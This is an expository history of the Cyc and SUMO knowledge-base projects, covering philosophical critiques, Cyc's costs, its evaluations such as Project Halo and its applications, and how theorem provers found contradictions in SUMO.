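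Dreyfus's main argument came from his brother Stuart's account of how people acquire skills. Beginners at chess follow rules about features that anyone can point to, such as how many pieces each side has left. More experienced players notice features of the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A grandmaster usually just sees the right move. Feigenbaum, Lenat's co-author, had argued that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that this was like claiming that people who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

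Critics objected that Dreyfus had only described how expertise feels, and that some hidden process involving symbols must still produce that expertise. For years he had no convincing alternative. By 1992 he could point to neural networks, which learn from examples of inputs and correct outputs without anyone supplying the rules. He was right that this approach had a future, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks. But he conceded that nobody had proved the rule-based approach impossible. Even if people don't use rules to tie their shoelaces, someone might still be able to write rules for tying them.

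A separate question is how hard the rules would be to write. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, discussed a children's story in which Janet wants to give Jack a kite for his birthday. He already has one, so he will make her take it back. Any four-year-old understands that "it" is the new kite. A builder might add the rule that people do not want two of the same thing, but this is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a child who already has too many marbles.

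Cyc's builders expected exceptions, so they made most of their rules true by default. A partial set of rules may still be useful even if the list of exceptions never ends.

### Smith on use and situation

Lenat and Feigenbaum defended Cyc in "On the Thresholds of Knowledge". They wrote it in 1987, according to Provo's *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (2022). They republished it in 1991 with a reply to "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia", a review by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith.

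Smith held that a statement's meaning depends on how people use it and in what situation. For example, the shop and the time that "the shop is open" refers to depend on where and when someone says it. To a customer it means that the staff are serving, but to a painter who has come to do the ceiling it may only mean that the door is unlocked. Cyc's builders could write such circumstances into a microtheory, but only as further statements, which somebody also has to interpret.

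Smith also thought they had underestimated the work of deciding what kinds of things there are. In a passage that Copeland quotes, he wrote that they proposed to do in a fairly short time "what others spend lives on". In a later book, Smith listed the assumptions behind early AI. One was that the world consists of discrete, well-defined objects that stand in unambiguous relations, though a half-melted statue does not fit that description well.

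Cyc's builders read encyclopedia articles, typed in the logic and discarded the English. Smith proposed that they keep the English and use the logic as an index to it, which would make Cyc a kind of active library catalog. People would then interpret the articles themselves, and a poor axiom would send them to the wrong article instead of producing a false conclusion.

### Lenat and Feigenbaum's answer

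Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a body was neither necessary nor sufficient for giving symbols meaning, and they considered the enthusiasm for robots close to mysticism. Language models have since learned a good deal of common sense from text, without a body. That supports Lenat and Feigenbaum against Brooks, who had written that typed input was no longer of interest. But it also counts against Lenat's argument that a program could not learn from text until people had typed in a large stock of common sense.

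They answered the charge that symbols lack a fixed meaning by proposing to add more axioms. A few statements about "inside" might be true of many relations, but each new statement rules some of them out. They argued that enough statements would leave few unintended readings.

They also wanted to settle such questions by building the program and seeing what it did. Lenat and Guha put Cyc's chance of success at 50 to 60 percent and said a failure might show whether the whole symbolic approach was flawed. Copeland doubted this. He wrote that the project might prove too difficult to finish, and then nobody would know much more about the approach than before.

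### A coin in a purse

The argument about adding axioms can be tested on a small example. Here are four:

| | In English | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing is inside itself. | ¬inside(x, x) |
| 2 | If one thing is inside a second, and the second is inside a third, the first is inside the third. | inside(x, y) ∧ inside(y, z) → inside(x, z) |
| 3 | The coin is inside the purse. | inside(Coin, Purse) |
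| 4 | The purse is inside the drawer. | inside(Purse, Drawer) |

These axioms are all true of an ordinary coin, purse and drawer. They are also true if Coin stands for the number 2, Purse for 4, Drawer for 12, and "inside" for "is smaller than", since no number is smaller than itself, 2 is smaller than 4, and so on. The axioms alone therefore don't determine whether the symbols refer to physical objects or to numbers.

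Now add a key, which is in the drawer next to the purse:

5. inside(Key, Drawer)
6. Key ≠ Purse ∧ ¬inside(Key, Purse) ∧ ¬inside(Purse, Key)

This rules out "is smaller than", because one of any two different numbers is always smaller. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that an extra axiom can remove an unintended reading, but another one survives. All six axioms are true if Key stands for 3 and "inside" means "is a smaller number that divides exactly into". Under this reading, 2 divides into 4, and both 3 and 4 divide into 12, but neither 3 nor 4 divides into the other.

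It might help to bring in a second idea, such as movement. When a drawer moves, so does everything inside it:

7. inside(x, y) ∧ moves(y) → moves(x)

But "moves" is also just a symbol, and it can stand for "is less than 100". If a number is less than 100, so is any smaller number that divides into it.

However many axioms there are, it is possible to construct an unintended reading of them. If every object has a serial number, each name can stand for the object's number instead of the object, and "inside" can hold between two numbers exactly when the first object is inside the second. Every other relation can be treated the same way. Whatever was true of the objects is then true of the numbers, so no further axiom can be true under one reading and false under the other. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a well-known argument of this kind around 1980.

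A defender of Cyc could correctly reply that nobody would read "inside" in such a contrived way, which matters when people use axioms to communicate. If someone replaced every name in Cyc with a code such as p17, a patient reader could probably work out many of the original names from a million statements, but not from six. However, they would do this by comparing the pattern of statements with a world they already know. Harnad asked how the program could make the connection without such a reader, and adding axioms does not answer that.

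More axioms can also make a program's conclusions worse. Copeland discusses a standard puzzle in which an assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda. The program has two default rules, that loaded guns stay loaded and that living people stay alive. One of these rules must fail. Either the gun stayed loaded and Freda died, or it somehow became unloaded and Freda lived. Guha's solution was to have Cyc choose the story in which every change has a known kind of cause. Cyc had a statement that shooting people kills them, but none about how a gun comes to be unloaded, so it chose the first story. If a builder then adds the true statement that taking out the bullets unloads a gun, both the death and the unloading have a known kind of cause, and Cyc can no longer choose between the stories.

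### Models that people interpret

Harnad's problem arises for a program that has to understand its own symbols, which many hand-built models don't have to do. For example, engineers might use a model to decide when to open the gates of a dam. It contains a symbol "level", which the engineers take to mean the height of the water above the base of the dam, and a gauge supplies the number. The model doesn't have to understand water, because its symbols get their meaning from the engineers and the gauge, and that is enough for this purpose.

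The axioms still cannot guarantee that the gauge measures what the engineers think it does. Suppose the gauge has slipped and reads 2 meters too low. If the reservoir has a surface of 2 square kilometers and gains 360,000 cubic meters of water in an hour, the model predicts a rise of 18 centimeters. The gauge also shows a rise of 18 centimeters, because the error is the same before and after. An axiom that the level cannot exceed 50 meters, the height of the dam, would expose a gauge that reads in feet, since a level of 38 meters would show up as 125, but it would not expose the slipped gauge. If the gates are supposed to open at 40 meters, they will stay shut when the water reaches that level, because the gauge will read 38. Someone has to go to the dam and measure to find the error.

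McDermott's objection has little force here, because computing a water level from inflow and outflow is deduction. Brooks's point about the bananas does apply, because a model written in terms of water levels leaves out whether the concrete has cracked, and no calculation inside the model will reveal this. Dreyfus's objection matters less for water than for people. An experienced dam keeper may notice that something is wrong without being able to say what, and the engineers can't type in a rule that nobody can state.

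Smith's objection applies in full, because the model now depends on people reading its symbols in the same way. To a flood engineer, "level" may mean the height of the water above the base of the dam. To a farmer who draws water from the reservoir, it may mean only the depth above the outlet pipe, since water below the pipe is out of reach. If the outlet is 15 meters above the base, a level of 20 means 20 meters of water behind the dam to the engineer and 35 meters to the farmer. Both can accept every axiom about how the level rises and falls without learning from the axioms that they disagree about what "level" means.

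## 1995 to 2026: what Cyc cost, what it was used for and how it scored

Lenat wanted to answer his critics by building Cyc and seeing what it could do. Cyc had about a million assertions when Cycorp took over the project in 1995, and the company kept adding assertions for almost three decades. Cyc's abilities are still hard to judge because Cycorp kept most of its methods and customers secret and only a few tests have published results.

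### Thirty million assertions

Cycorp never published regular figures for Cyc's size or cost. The figures below come from Lenat's articles and talks, Cycorp's marketing papers, reports by Thompson and Stanford Magazine, and the University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a set of lecture slides. The labor and cost in the last row come from a later tally of figures that Lenat, Cycorp and the press had released.

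| Year | Assertions | Person-years | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 | – | Lenat |
| 2001–2002 | 1.5 million | 600 | $60 million | Thompson; Stanford Magazine |
| 2015 | 15 million | – | – | Lenat |
| 2017 | 21 million | about 1,000 | $120 million | University of Mannheim |
| 2021 | over 25 million | – | – | Cycorp |
| 2022 | about 30 million | 2,000 | $200 million | Lenat; later tally |

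The labor figures do not fit together well. Going from 600 person-years in 2002 to 1,000 in 2017 would take a staff of only about 27, but Cycorp employed between 50 and 200 people. Reaching 2,000 in the next five years would take a staff of 200. A steady staff of 70 would account for the whole increase from 2002 to 2022, so the 2017 estimate is probably too low. The costs for 2002 and 2022 both come to exactly $100,000 per person-year, which suggests that somebody may have calculated them from the labor figures.

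Even the lower estimates are far above the early plans. One plan, quoted in the Mannheim slides, was for 350 person-years and 250,000 rules. Cyc has taken nearly six times that labor and has 120 times as many assertions as the plan had rules, although many of the assertions are simpler than rules.

### What one assertion cost

Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, estimated the cost of adding one statement to a large knowledge base. A triple is a statement with three parts, such as "Paris – capital of – France". For hand-written axioms like Cyc's, the estimate is $2 to $6 each, calculated by dividing the total cost by the number of axioms. Dividing $120 million by 21 million axioms gives $5.71.

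The later tally lists a cost of about $5 per assertion from 1990 to 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. Neither figure fits the table. Between 1995 and 2002, Cyc gained half a million assertions and used 500 person-years of work. At $100,000 per person-year, that is $100 per assertion. The 1995 figure may leave out some of the staff, but dividing the total of $60 million by all 1.5 million assertions still gives $40 per assertion.

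After 2015, Cyc gained about 15 million assertions. At $0.70 each, these would have cost $10.5 million, enough to pay 15 people for seven years. The figure could be right if the rest of the company was doing other work. The new assertions may also have been easier to write, since a bank's written procedures take less effort to formalize than common knowledge about statues.

Cyc cost $200 million over the life of the project and accumulated 30 million assertions. That is a little under $7 per assertion, or about eight minutes of work, which is a tenth of Lenat's estimate for a rule.

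### A crisis in the Persian Gulf

Knowledge this expensive is a better investment if people can reuse it. The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested this in High Performance Knowledge Bases, a three-year program that ended in 1999 and cost $34 million. DARPA wanted developers to be able to build knowledge bases of about a million axioms quickly, largely from parts that others had written. More than 15 companies, universities and laboratories, including Cycorp, took part and shared an upper ontology of about 3,000 very general terms taken from Cyc.

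One test problem was a fictional crisis in which Saudi Arabia bombs Iran and Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz. A typical question was what risks Iran would face in closing the strait. The answer key listed five, including economic sanctions and a limited military response.

The organizers published about 100 sample questions in advance. To keep the teams from typing in the answers, the organizers turned the samples into templates with blanks for the country, the action and the time, which could produce billions of questions. The evaluation took a month in mid-1998, and the organizers changed the scenario while it was under way.

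By then the teams had written tens of thousands of axioms. The evaluation had a low standard for success, since its main purpose was to find out whether anyone could build systems this large that did something interesting without breaking down.

Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999), in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, studied how much existing knowledge the teams reused in the first year. They found that some kinds of knowledge helped more than others and that several factors affected how much the builders used. The size of a knowledge base, even one with a million assertions, is therefore a poor guide to how much work it will save.

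Reuse also takes work. Chaudhri's *Using Prior Knowledge* describes five steps for one of the program's knowledge bases. The builders had to translate the old knowledge into their own system's language, understand it, extract the part they needed, reformulate it, and merge it with the rest of their knowledge base.

Even within one team, four groups that started from the same 3,000 terms built somewhat independent knowledge bases, and Stanford had to combine three of them after the first year. The shared terms let every group classify the closing of a strait as an event, but each group still had to decide how to describe what happens next.

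DARPA's next program, Rapid Knowledge Formation, began in 2000 and aimed to let specialists enter what they knew without help from a logician. Cycorp built an entry tool for it called KRAKEN, which went through three annual evaluations. One test in the program covered about ten pages of a biology textbook, but its questions did not come from an established exam.

### A chemistry exam

The best comparison of Cyc with other systems is Project Halo, which used an established exam. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, ran the project. Allen wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that would contain much of the world's science and teach it to students. In a six-month pilot starting in 2002, Vulcan paid three teams to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The pages were part of the syllabus for the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high-school students take for college credit.

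The teams had four months for the encoding. Vulcan then locked their systems away and released 100 new questions in the style of the exam. The systems could not read English, so the teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their systems' formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations left nothing out and gave no hints. The systems then ran without help, and three chemistry professors graded the answers and explanations.

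| | SRI International | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a library of general concepts | nothing | OpenCyc and parts of Cyc |
| Who wrote the axioms | engineers with four chemists | engineers | engineers |
| Multiple choice, correct | about 70% | about 70% | just over 50% |
| Time for the exam | 5 hours | 2 hours | over 12 hours |
| Time after later improvements | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 27 hours |

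The systems scored between about 30 and 50 percent for correctness on the whole exam. Vulcan had set out to make the test too hard and was surprised at how well they did. It judged the result comparable to a 3 on the exam's scale of 1 to 5, slightly above the students' average of 2.82. That judgment assumes that SRI's system, the best of the three, would have done as well on the rest of the syllabus. Unlike the systems, the students also had to read the questions themselves.

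Cyc came last, though not by much. It was slightly ahead in the section with detailed calculations. It lost marks on multiple choice partly because it sometimes answered with several letters, and the graders gave those answers no credit. It did this when it could not prove any of the five options and could not rule out all but one.

A third section went a little beyond the syllabus and called for some common sense. SRI was clearly ahead on this section, although the organizers had expected Cyc to do well. Cyc's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the others, but Cycorp could not show that the extra knowledge had made a measurable difference.

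Vulcan had chosen these pages because they were fairly self-contained, so Cyc's general knowledge could help less than it would with, for example, a question about a hospital. But Ontoprise had started from nothing four months earlier and still scored higher overall than Cyc.

Cyc's explanations were also the least readable. Cyc could turn any step of its reasoning into English automatically, whereas the other teams wrote templates by hand for the steps they thought important. As a result, Cyc's explanations included every arithmetic step, and some ran to more than 16 pages. One professor said that no question on the exam needed more than half a page. The graders rarely found a mistake in Cyc's reasoning, but they complained that the chemistry was hard to find in the explanations.

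The organizers examined every lost point and found that in many cases a team had written something incorrect, left out an assumption or chosen the wrong level of detail. They thought chemists would have prevented many of these mistakes. SRI's four chemists had condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of laws and terms before anyone wrote axioms, and the other two teams said afterward that they would use chemists next time.

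Ontoprise's experience shows how far a textbook is from being a set of axioms. Its engineers first encoded the text without looking at Vulcan's sample questions, and the resulting system could handle about 30 percent of them. They then used the questions to find and fix gaps until it could handle about 70 percent.

The cost was about $10,000 per page, or $700,000 per team. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million, and the organizers wrote that the price would have to fall considerably before a Digital Aristotle was realistic.

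### The pH of a weak acid

All three systems failed badly on a few questions. One asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and then asked whether the result was acceptable. The pH of pure water is 7, and acids bring it down. It depends on the concentration of hydrogen ions, written [H⁺], and the usual shortcut counts only the ions that the acid releases. The question gave an acid constant Kₐ of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a concentration c of 10⁻⁵:

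[H⁺] ≈ √(Kₐc) = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, so pH ≈ 7.4

According to this calculation, adding an acid to water has made it alkaline, which is impossible. The shortcut leaves out the hydrogen ions that come from the water. Chemists account for these with another constant, K_w, which is 10⁻¹⁴:

[H⁺] ≈ √(Kₐc + K_w) = √(1.13 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 1.06 × 10⁻⁷, so pH ≈ 6.97

In most exam questions the acid releases far more ions than the water does, so a program that uses only the shortcut will get them right. Nothing in the formula shows when it stops working. To detect the error, the program would need an axiom that an acid cannot raise the pH of water above 7, and would have to check its answer against it before reporting the answer. The organizers suspected that questions like this one were hard because a system has to reason about its own method, and none of the three was built to do so.

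Another question was how the 3 in HNO₃, which is the number of oxygen atoms in a molecule of nitric acid, differs from a 3 written in front of the formula, which is the number of molecules. All three systems contained enough knowledge to work this out, but none had a method for comparing two things and listing the differences. McDermott had warned in 1987 that true statements do not supply the methods for using them.

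### Terrorists and dolphins

Cycorp meanwhile needed revenue. The search engine Lycos used Cyc until 2001 to work out which meaning of a word users intended, and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline used it to manage a thesaurus of chemical and medical terms. Later customers included Goldman Sachs. By 2002, the military had provided $25 million of the $60 million spent. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

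Only two applications have detailed public descriptions. One is the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which Cycorp built for the US government. It lasted from 2004 to 2008 and covered more than 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks in over 200,000 assertions. Most of the assertions were simple facts, such as when someone founded a group. An intelligence specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 of these an hour.

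An analyst typed a question in fairly formal English. Cyc looked for fragments of CycL that might match, and the analyst clicked on the ones that did. Cyc then combined them into a query and returned the answers with the reasoning behind them. One question was which terrorists would be capable of learning to make which biological agents. Cyc had to infer the answers, since nobody had entered a list of who could learn what.

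*U.S. News & World Report* wrote in 2003 that Cyc had suggested terrorists might send anthrax through the mail, six months before someone did. It also reported that, when asked about an attack on Hoover Dam, Cyc had produced a scenario in which al-Qaeda had trained a school of 1,000 dolphins to carry explosives.

The dam is on the Colorado River, far inland in the Nevada desert. Cyc presumably lacked axioms about where dolphins live, how hard they are to train, or how much attention a thousand of them would attract. A mistake like this does little harm when people read the output, because an analyst can dismiss it. The anthrax prediction is harder to judge, because a program that suggests enough attacks will eventually suggest one that happens, and nobody has published the full list of Cyc's suggestions.

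### Heart patients in Cleveland

The other well-described application answered researchers' questions at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, from 2007. For example, a researcher might look for all "aortic valve replacement patients with a pericardial aortic valve" to compare how they had done after surgery. As in the terrorism system, Cyc offered fragments of a formal query and the researcher picked the right ones. Cyc then translated the question, sent it to a separate database of patient records and did some further reasoning on the results. By 2012 the database contained 120 million triples.

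Lenat said in 2019 that the clinic's system had needed only 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 percent of Cyc, and that 95 percent of the assertions it used in answering questions had already been in Cyc. The 0.5 percent figure implies a total of 24 million assertions, which is about right for the late 2010s. But Cyc had only 15 million in 2015 and presumably fewer when the clinic's project began, so the share at the time was at least 0.8 percent.

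The second percentage is weaker evidence that common sense is useful than it seems, because it depends on what one counts. Suppose an answer uses one new assertion about a type of heart valve and 19 old ones, such as that surgery is an event and that patients are people. Then 95 percent of the assertions are old, but a programmer could have typed those 19 in a few minutes, or written a program that did not need them.

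A better test would have another team build the same system without Cyc and compare the labor. Nobody seems to have done this for the clinic, but Project Halo came close, and the team that started from scratch there did better. A former Cycorp employee, writing anonymously on Hacker News, suspected that ordinary database software could have produced much of what Cyc did. Another comment described programmers writing special-purpose code late at night to get answers that Lenat believed Cyc had derived from general principles. Anonymous complaints are weak evidence by themselves, but these agree with what Halo's organizers measured.

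### Where to put a new fact

Cycorp's staff could ask each other how Cyc worked, but outsiders had to work it out for themselves. In 2010, Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran published a study of how usable Cyc was for outsiders. They examined ResearchCyc, a version that Cycorp gave to researchers for free.

Anyone who adds an assertion to Cyc has to put it in a microtheory. For example, a researcher could put the assertion that wool shrinks in hot water under clothing, materials or housework. Cyc will only use the assertion for questions in the microtheory the researcher chooses or in others that inherit from it. If the researcher chooses housework, a question about clothing may go unanswered even though the answer is in the knowledge base.

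ResearchCyc's hierarchy of microtheories was little help in choosing one, because every microtheory was linked directly to the top one, even if it also sat several levels below it. The microtheory about clothing, for example, was a special case of one about artifacts, which was a special case of one containing the vocabulary for artifacts, which came under the top microtheory. Because of the direct links, someone looking one level down from the top would see more than 20,000 microtheories side by side.

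The extra links were all correct, since clothing comes under the top microtheory. They didn't harm Cyc's reasoning, but they hid the structure people needed to see. This helps explain why even trained ontologists were slow to choose where to place an assertion. At three minutes each, placing 1,000 new assertions would take 50 hours.

### The end of OpenCyc

From the early 2000s, Cycorp offered the public a free, smaller version of Cyc called OpenCyc. The first release had 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts. OpenCyc 4.0, released in June 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about 2.1 million facts, but most of these only assigned things to categories, like "a penguin is a bird". It included few of the rules that make such facts useful.

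Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in early 2017. It said that the versions had diverged and that people had begun to mistake OpenCyc, which was only a fragment, for Cyc itself. ResearchCyc ended around 2019. The company had already taken most of its manuals and vocabulary lists off the web between 2014 and 2016, around when it began to focus on commercial customers.

OpenCyc never had the rules that Cyc was known for, so its removal was a modest loss for people who wanted to use common sense in their own programs. The loss of ResearchCyc matters more to anyone who wants to evaluate Cyc, because outsiders can no longer type in a question and look at the axioms behind the answer.

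### Learning by reading

Cyc took until about 2015 to reach 15 million assertions, much longer than Lenat had predicted. In 2001 he told reporters that internet volunteers would add ten million assertions in 2002 and that Cyc would have 100 million by 2007, about as many as a typical person has. He expected it to have learned everything humanity collectively knows by 2011, and to run its own experiments after that.

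Cycorp tried several ways to add knowledge to Cyc faster. In 2005 it released FACTory, an online game in which players marked statements as true, false or meaningless. In 2006 Panton and colleagues described a more ambitious system that found sentences, translated them into CycL and checked the translations against what was already in Cyc. Human reviewers judged about half of the results correct.

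That accuracy is useful if a person checks every result before adding it, but far too low otherwise. If each statement has an even chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all five premises of a conclusion are true is only 3 percent.

Lenat said in 2015 that Cyc had 95 percent of the knowledge it needed to start learning by itself. In 2023, when Cyc had about twice as many assertions, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked every axiom by hand before it went in. They had to confirm that the axiom was true by default, general enough and in the right microtheory.

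According to Lenat, the remaining obstacle was understanding ordinary English, and he now hoped to use language models for that. Cyc eventually had 30 times as many assertions as in 1995, but it still couldn't read well enough to learn without supervision.

Lenat liked to illustrate the problem with pronoun puzzles named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Researchers have turned such puzzles into public benchmarks, and language models now solve most of them, but Cycorp has not published a score for Cyc.

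### Was Cyc a failure?

In 2016 Lenat told *MIT Technology Review* that he was now selling Cyc more widely partly because of its "doneness". He meant that the common sense was largely in place and that most of the missing knowledge belonged to specialized fields such as finance or oncology.

In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Domingos sees little value in hand-written knowledge of any kind. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who is much more sympathetic to it, wrote in 2016 that this opinion was more or less common even among researchers who represent knowledge in logic. He added that anyone asked what interesting thing people had done with Cyc would be mostly at a loss.

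Davis and Marcus pointed out in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and what it could do. Several organizations had tested it but kept the results private. Outsiders could not tell how much of the knowledge base was common sense and how much was about medical records or terrorism.

This is the fairest of the verdicts, and it undercuts Lenat's claim as well as Domingos's. If outsiders can't see how much common sense Cyc has, they can't confirm that it is nearly complete. The harsher verdict fits the project's original goal, since Cyc never learned by itself and the dates Lenat gave for this kept passing. It fits the company less well, because Cycorp supported itself financially without taking on debt, which few AI companies of its generation managed.

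It did so largely by going back to the kind of work that Cyc was supposed to make obsolete. At a 2018 meeting of expert-systems pioneers, Cycorp's speaker called it "the last surviving large expert system company". Most of its known products answer questions in one field for one customer, after people have spent months entering the necessary knowledge. Cyc's general knowledge may have made this work cheaper, but there is little published evidence that it did, apart from Lenat's figures for the Cleveland Clinic.

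Lenat died in 2023. Cycorp was still advertising Cyc on its website in 2026, mainly to businesses. The latest version with a public release number, 6.1, dates from November 2017.

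## 2000 to 2026: SUMO and the contradictions that theorem provers found

Cycorp kept most of Cyc private. In May 2000, a group of engineers, philosophers and information scientists started a mailing list to write a public upper ontology instead. In December the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, approved them as a working group. They wanted a standard with 1,000 to 2,500 general terms and about ten defining statements for each. A company could then link its database to the standard instead of to every other company's database.

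Ian Niles and Adam Pease at the company Teknowledge wrote the best-known draft, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO). In *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology* (2001), they called Cyc extremely impressive but objected that Cycorp had released only a small part of it and that its contents had not been extensively peer-reviewed.

### Merging other people's ontologies

Niles and Pease began by collecting every general ontology they could find that had no licensing restrictions, including axioms about time, a theory of boundaries and a philosophical theory of holes. They translated these into one language and then had to make them fit together, which was harder.

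Some concepts had no counterpart in the other ontologies and only needed a place in SUMO. Others were the same idea in different terms. For example, one theory of parts and wholes starts from "part of" and another from "overlaps", but either term can be defined using the other. Niles and Pease dropped a few concepts that engineers were unlikely to need, such as "Mediating Entity", anything that brings two other things into a relationship. Concepts that overlapped only partly were the hardest to handle. For example, "class" and "set" behave almost alike, and SUMO kept both.

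SUMO puts objects, such as Napoleon, and processes, such as his death, in separate categories. Some people on the mailing list held that an object is completely present at every moment, while a process is spread out over time. Others held that everything is spread out over time, so Napoleon is a stretch of space and time 51 years long and differs from his death only in degree. No compromise was possible, because an ontology that includes both views contradicts itself. Niles and Pease chose the first view because several of the theories they wanted to include depended on it. They also considered a suggestion from the logician Chris Menzel to keep a shared core and put incompatible theories in separate packages below it, much like Cyc's microtheories.

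In July 2001 SUMO had 654 terms and 2,351 statements. By 2023, with its extensions, it had about 20,000 concepts and 80,000 hand-written statements, according to *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory* (Brown, Pease and Urban, 2023). An upper layer of about 1,000 terms sits above a middle layer and domain ontologies on subjects such as geography and weather.

Niles and Pease also linked SUMO to WordNet, a database that sorts English words into 117,659 groups of synonyms. A link can mean that the word and the SUMO term are equivalent, as with "horse" and Horse, or that the word has a narrower meaning. In *Black-box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies Using WordNet*, Álvez, Lucio and Rigau (2017) counted 1,739 groups of adjectives and adverbs with no link, about 1.5 percent of the total, although the SUMO home page describes the mapping as covering all of WordNet.

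The working group never produced the single standard it had planned. The IEEE owns SUMO, and Pease still edits it. In *Categories in Top-Level Ontologies*, Jansen and Smith (2025) describe SUMO as an early candidate for that standard and report that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have recognized Basic Formal Ontology. Smith helped create Basic Formal Ontology, so he is not neutral. The recognition confirms that an ontology meets a list of requirements, which others could meet too, so it falls short of the single standard the IEEE group had hoped for.

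### Proving anything from a contradiction

SUMO is written in SUO-KIF, a language that is mostly first-order logic, so theorem provers (programs that search for proofs) can work with it. SUMO's builders want the whole ontology to be consistent, whereas Cyc's builders settled for consistency within each microtheory.

Consistency matters because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a model of a dam implies both P, that a gate is open at noon, and ¬P, that it is not. Let Q be any statement, and let ∨ mean "or".

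| | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P ∧ ¬P | The model implies both. |
| 2 | P ∨ Q | P is true, and "or" needs only one true half. |
| 3 | Q | ¬P rules out the first half of line 2. |

If Q is "the water never rises above the dam", the verifier now has a proof that the dam is safe, and every step is valid. If Q is instead "the water will rise above the dam tomorrow", the same three lines prove that too.

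A safety proof shows that every behavior the model allows is safe. A contradictory model allows no behavior, so it allows no unsafe behavior either. Such a model is the opposite of a sound over-approximation, which must allow everything the real system can do.

Most provers add the negation of the desired conclusion to the axioms and search for a contradiction. Pease and Schulz point out in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* that if the resulting proof never uses the negated conclusion, the axioms contradict each other and the proof is worthless. Checking for this is a partial safeguard, but it requires the proof itself, not just a report that the prover found one.

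### The attack that killed 0 = 2 people

A contradiction in a large ontology usually takes several inference steps to derive, and the axioms behind it may come from different authors.

Horrocks and Voronkov (2006), in *Reasoning Support for Expressive Ontology Languages Using a Theorem Prover*, ran the prover Vampire on several versions of SUMO and found many axioms causing contradictions in all of them. One contradiction in the July 2004 version concerned ListFn, which makes a list from any number of items. SUMO classified ListFn both as a relation with a variable number of arguments, which under one axiom has no fixed number of arguments, and as a "total valued relation", which under another axiom must have one. Vampire found this contradiction among about 5,000 axioms in 34.5 seconds, or 2.7 seconds with better settings.

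The theorem prover Vampire found another contradiction in an ontology of terrorism built on SUMO, which had about 18,000 axioms. One statement gave the number of deaths in a 1992 knife attack as 0, and another as 2. These two statements are consistent on their own, because neither limits an attack to one death count. But a third axiom equated the death count with the number of victims who were dead just afterward, and from all three Vampire derived 0 = 2.

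Someone had mistakenly given two different attacks the same name. The prover could detect the error only because the death counts differed. If both attacks had killed two people, the ontology would have been consistent but would have recorded the two attacks as one.

### A contest with a $100 prize

In 2008, SUMO became part of an annual competition for theorem provers. In *Large Theory Reasoning with SUMO at CASC*, Pease, Sutcliffe and colleagues describe the 35 questions behind the SUMO problems. One is whether a banana slug is an invertebrate. The problem states that the slug is an animal without a spinal column and that such animals are not vertebrates. SUMO contains the axiom that every animal is either a vertebrate or an invertebrate. The answer follows easily from the right axioms, but the prover has to pick them out from thousands of others.

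Each question came in three versions, with about 11,000, 17,000 and 67,000 axioms, which made 105 problems in total. The smallest set was enough to answer every question, and the extra axioms in the larger sets were distractions. In tests before the competition, the best prover solved 31 problems, none of them with the largest set.

The winning system, Kryštof Hoder's SInE, solved 55 or 59 of the 105 problems in later tests (the paper gives both figures). It put a filter in front of an existing prover. The filter starts with the symbols in the question, selects axioms that seem to define them, and repeats this for any new symbols in those axioms. According to the SUMO website, provers took three minutes on easy problems in 2007 but only about three seconds on much harder ones by 2011.

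The organizers also offered $100 for each of the three sets of axioms to anyone who could prove it consistent or find a contradiction. Hoder was the only entrant, and he found a contradiction in the middle set. This casts some doubt on the scores for that set, since a prover could in principle have "solved" any of its problems by using the contradiction.

### Napoleon, Wellington and the union of two sets

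Filters like Hoder's also made contradictions easier to look for. Without a question to guide its search, a prover often makes little progress in a large ontology. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues therefore picked symbols from a version of SUMO with 55,588 statements, extracted the axioms related to each symbol, and gave the prover three seconds to check each subset.

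They tested 48,600 subsets this way. The prover found contradictions in 653 and showed that 6,566 were consistent. It ran out of time on the other 85 percent.

All 653 contradictions involved the same axiom, a definition of the union of two sets. Schulz and colleagues blamed a mix-up between two relations, "instance" and "member". In SUMO's early design, a sheep is an instance of the class of sheep but a member of its flock.

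The printed axiom has another problem. Under it, a thing U is the union of two sets exactly when a certain condition holds, and that condition is an if–then statement whose first half requires U to be a set. An if–then statement with a false first half counts as true, so anything that is not a set meets the condition. Napoleon and Wellington are not sets, so each is the union of any two sets. Two sets have only one union, so the axiom implies that Napoleon and Wellington are the same person.

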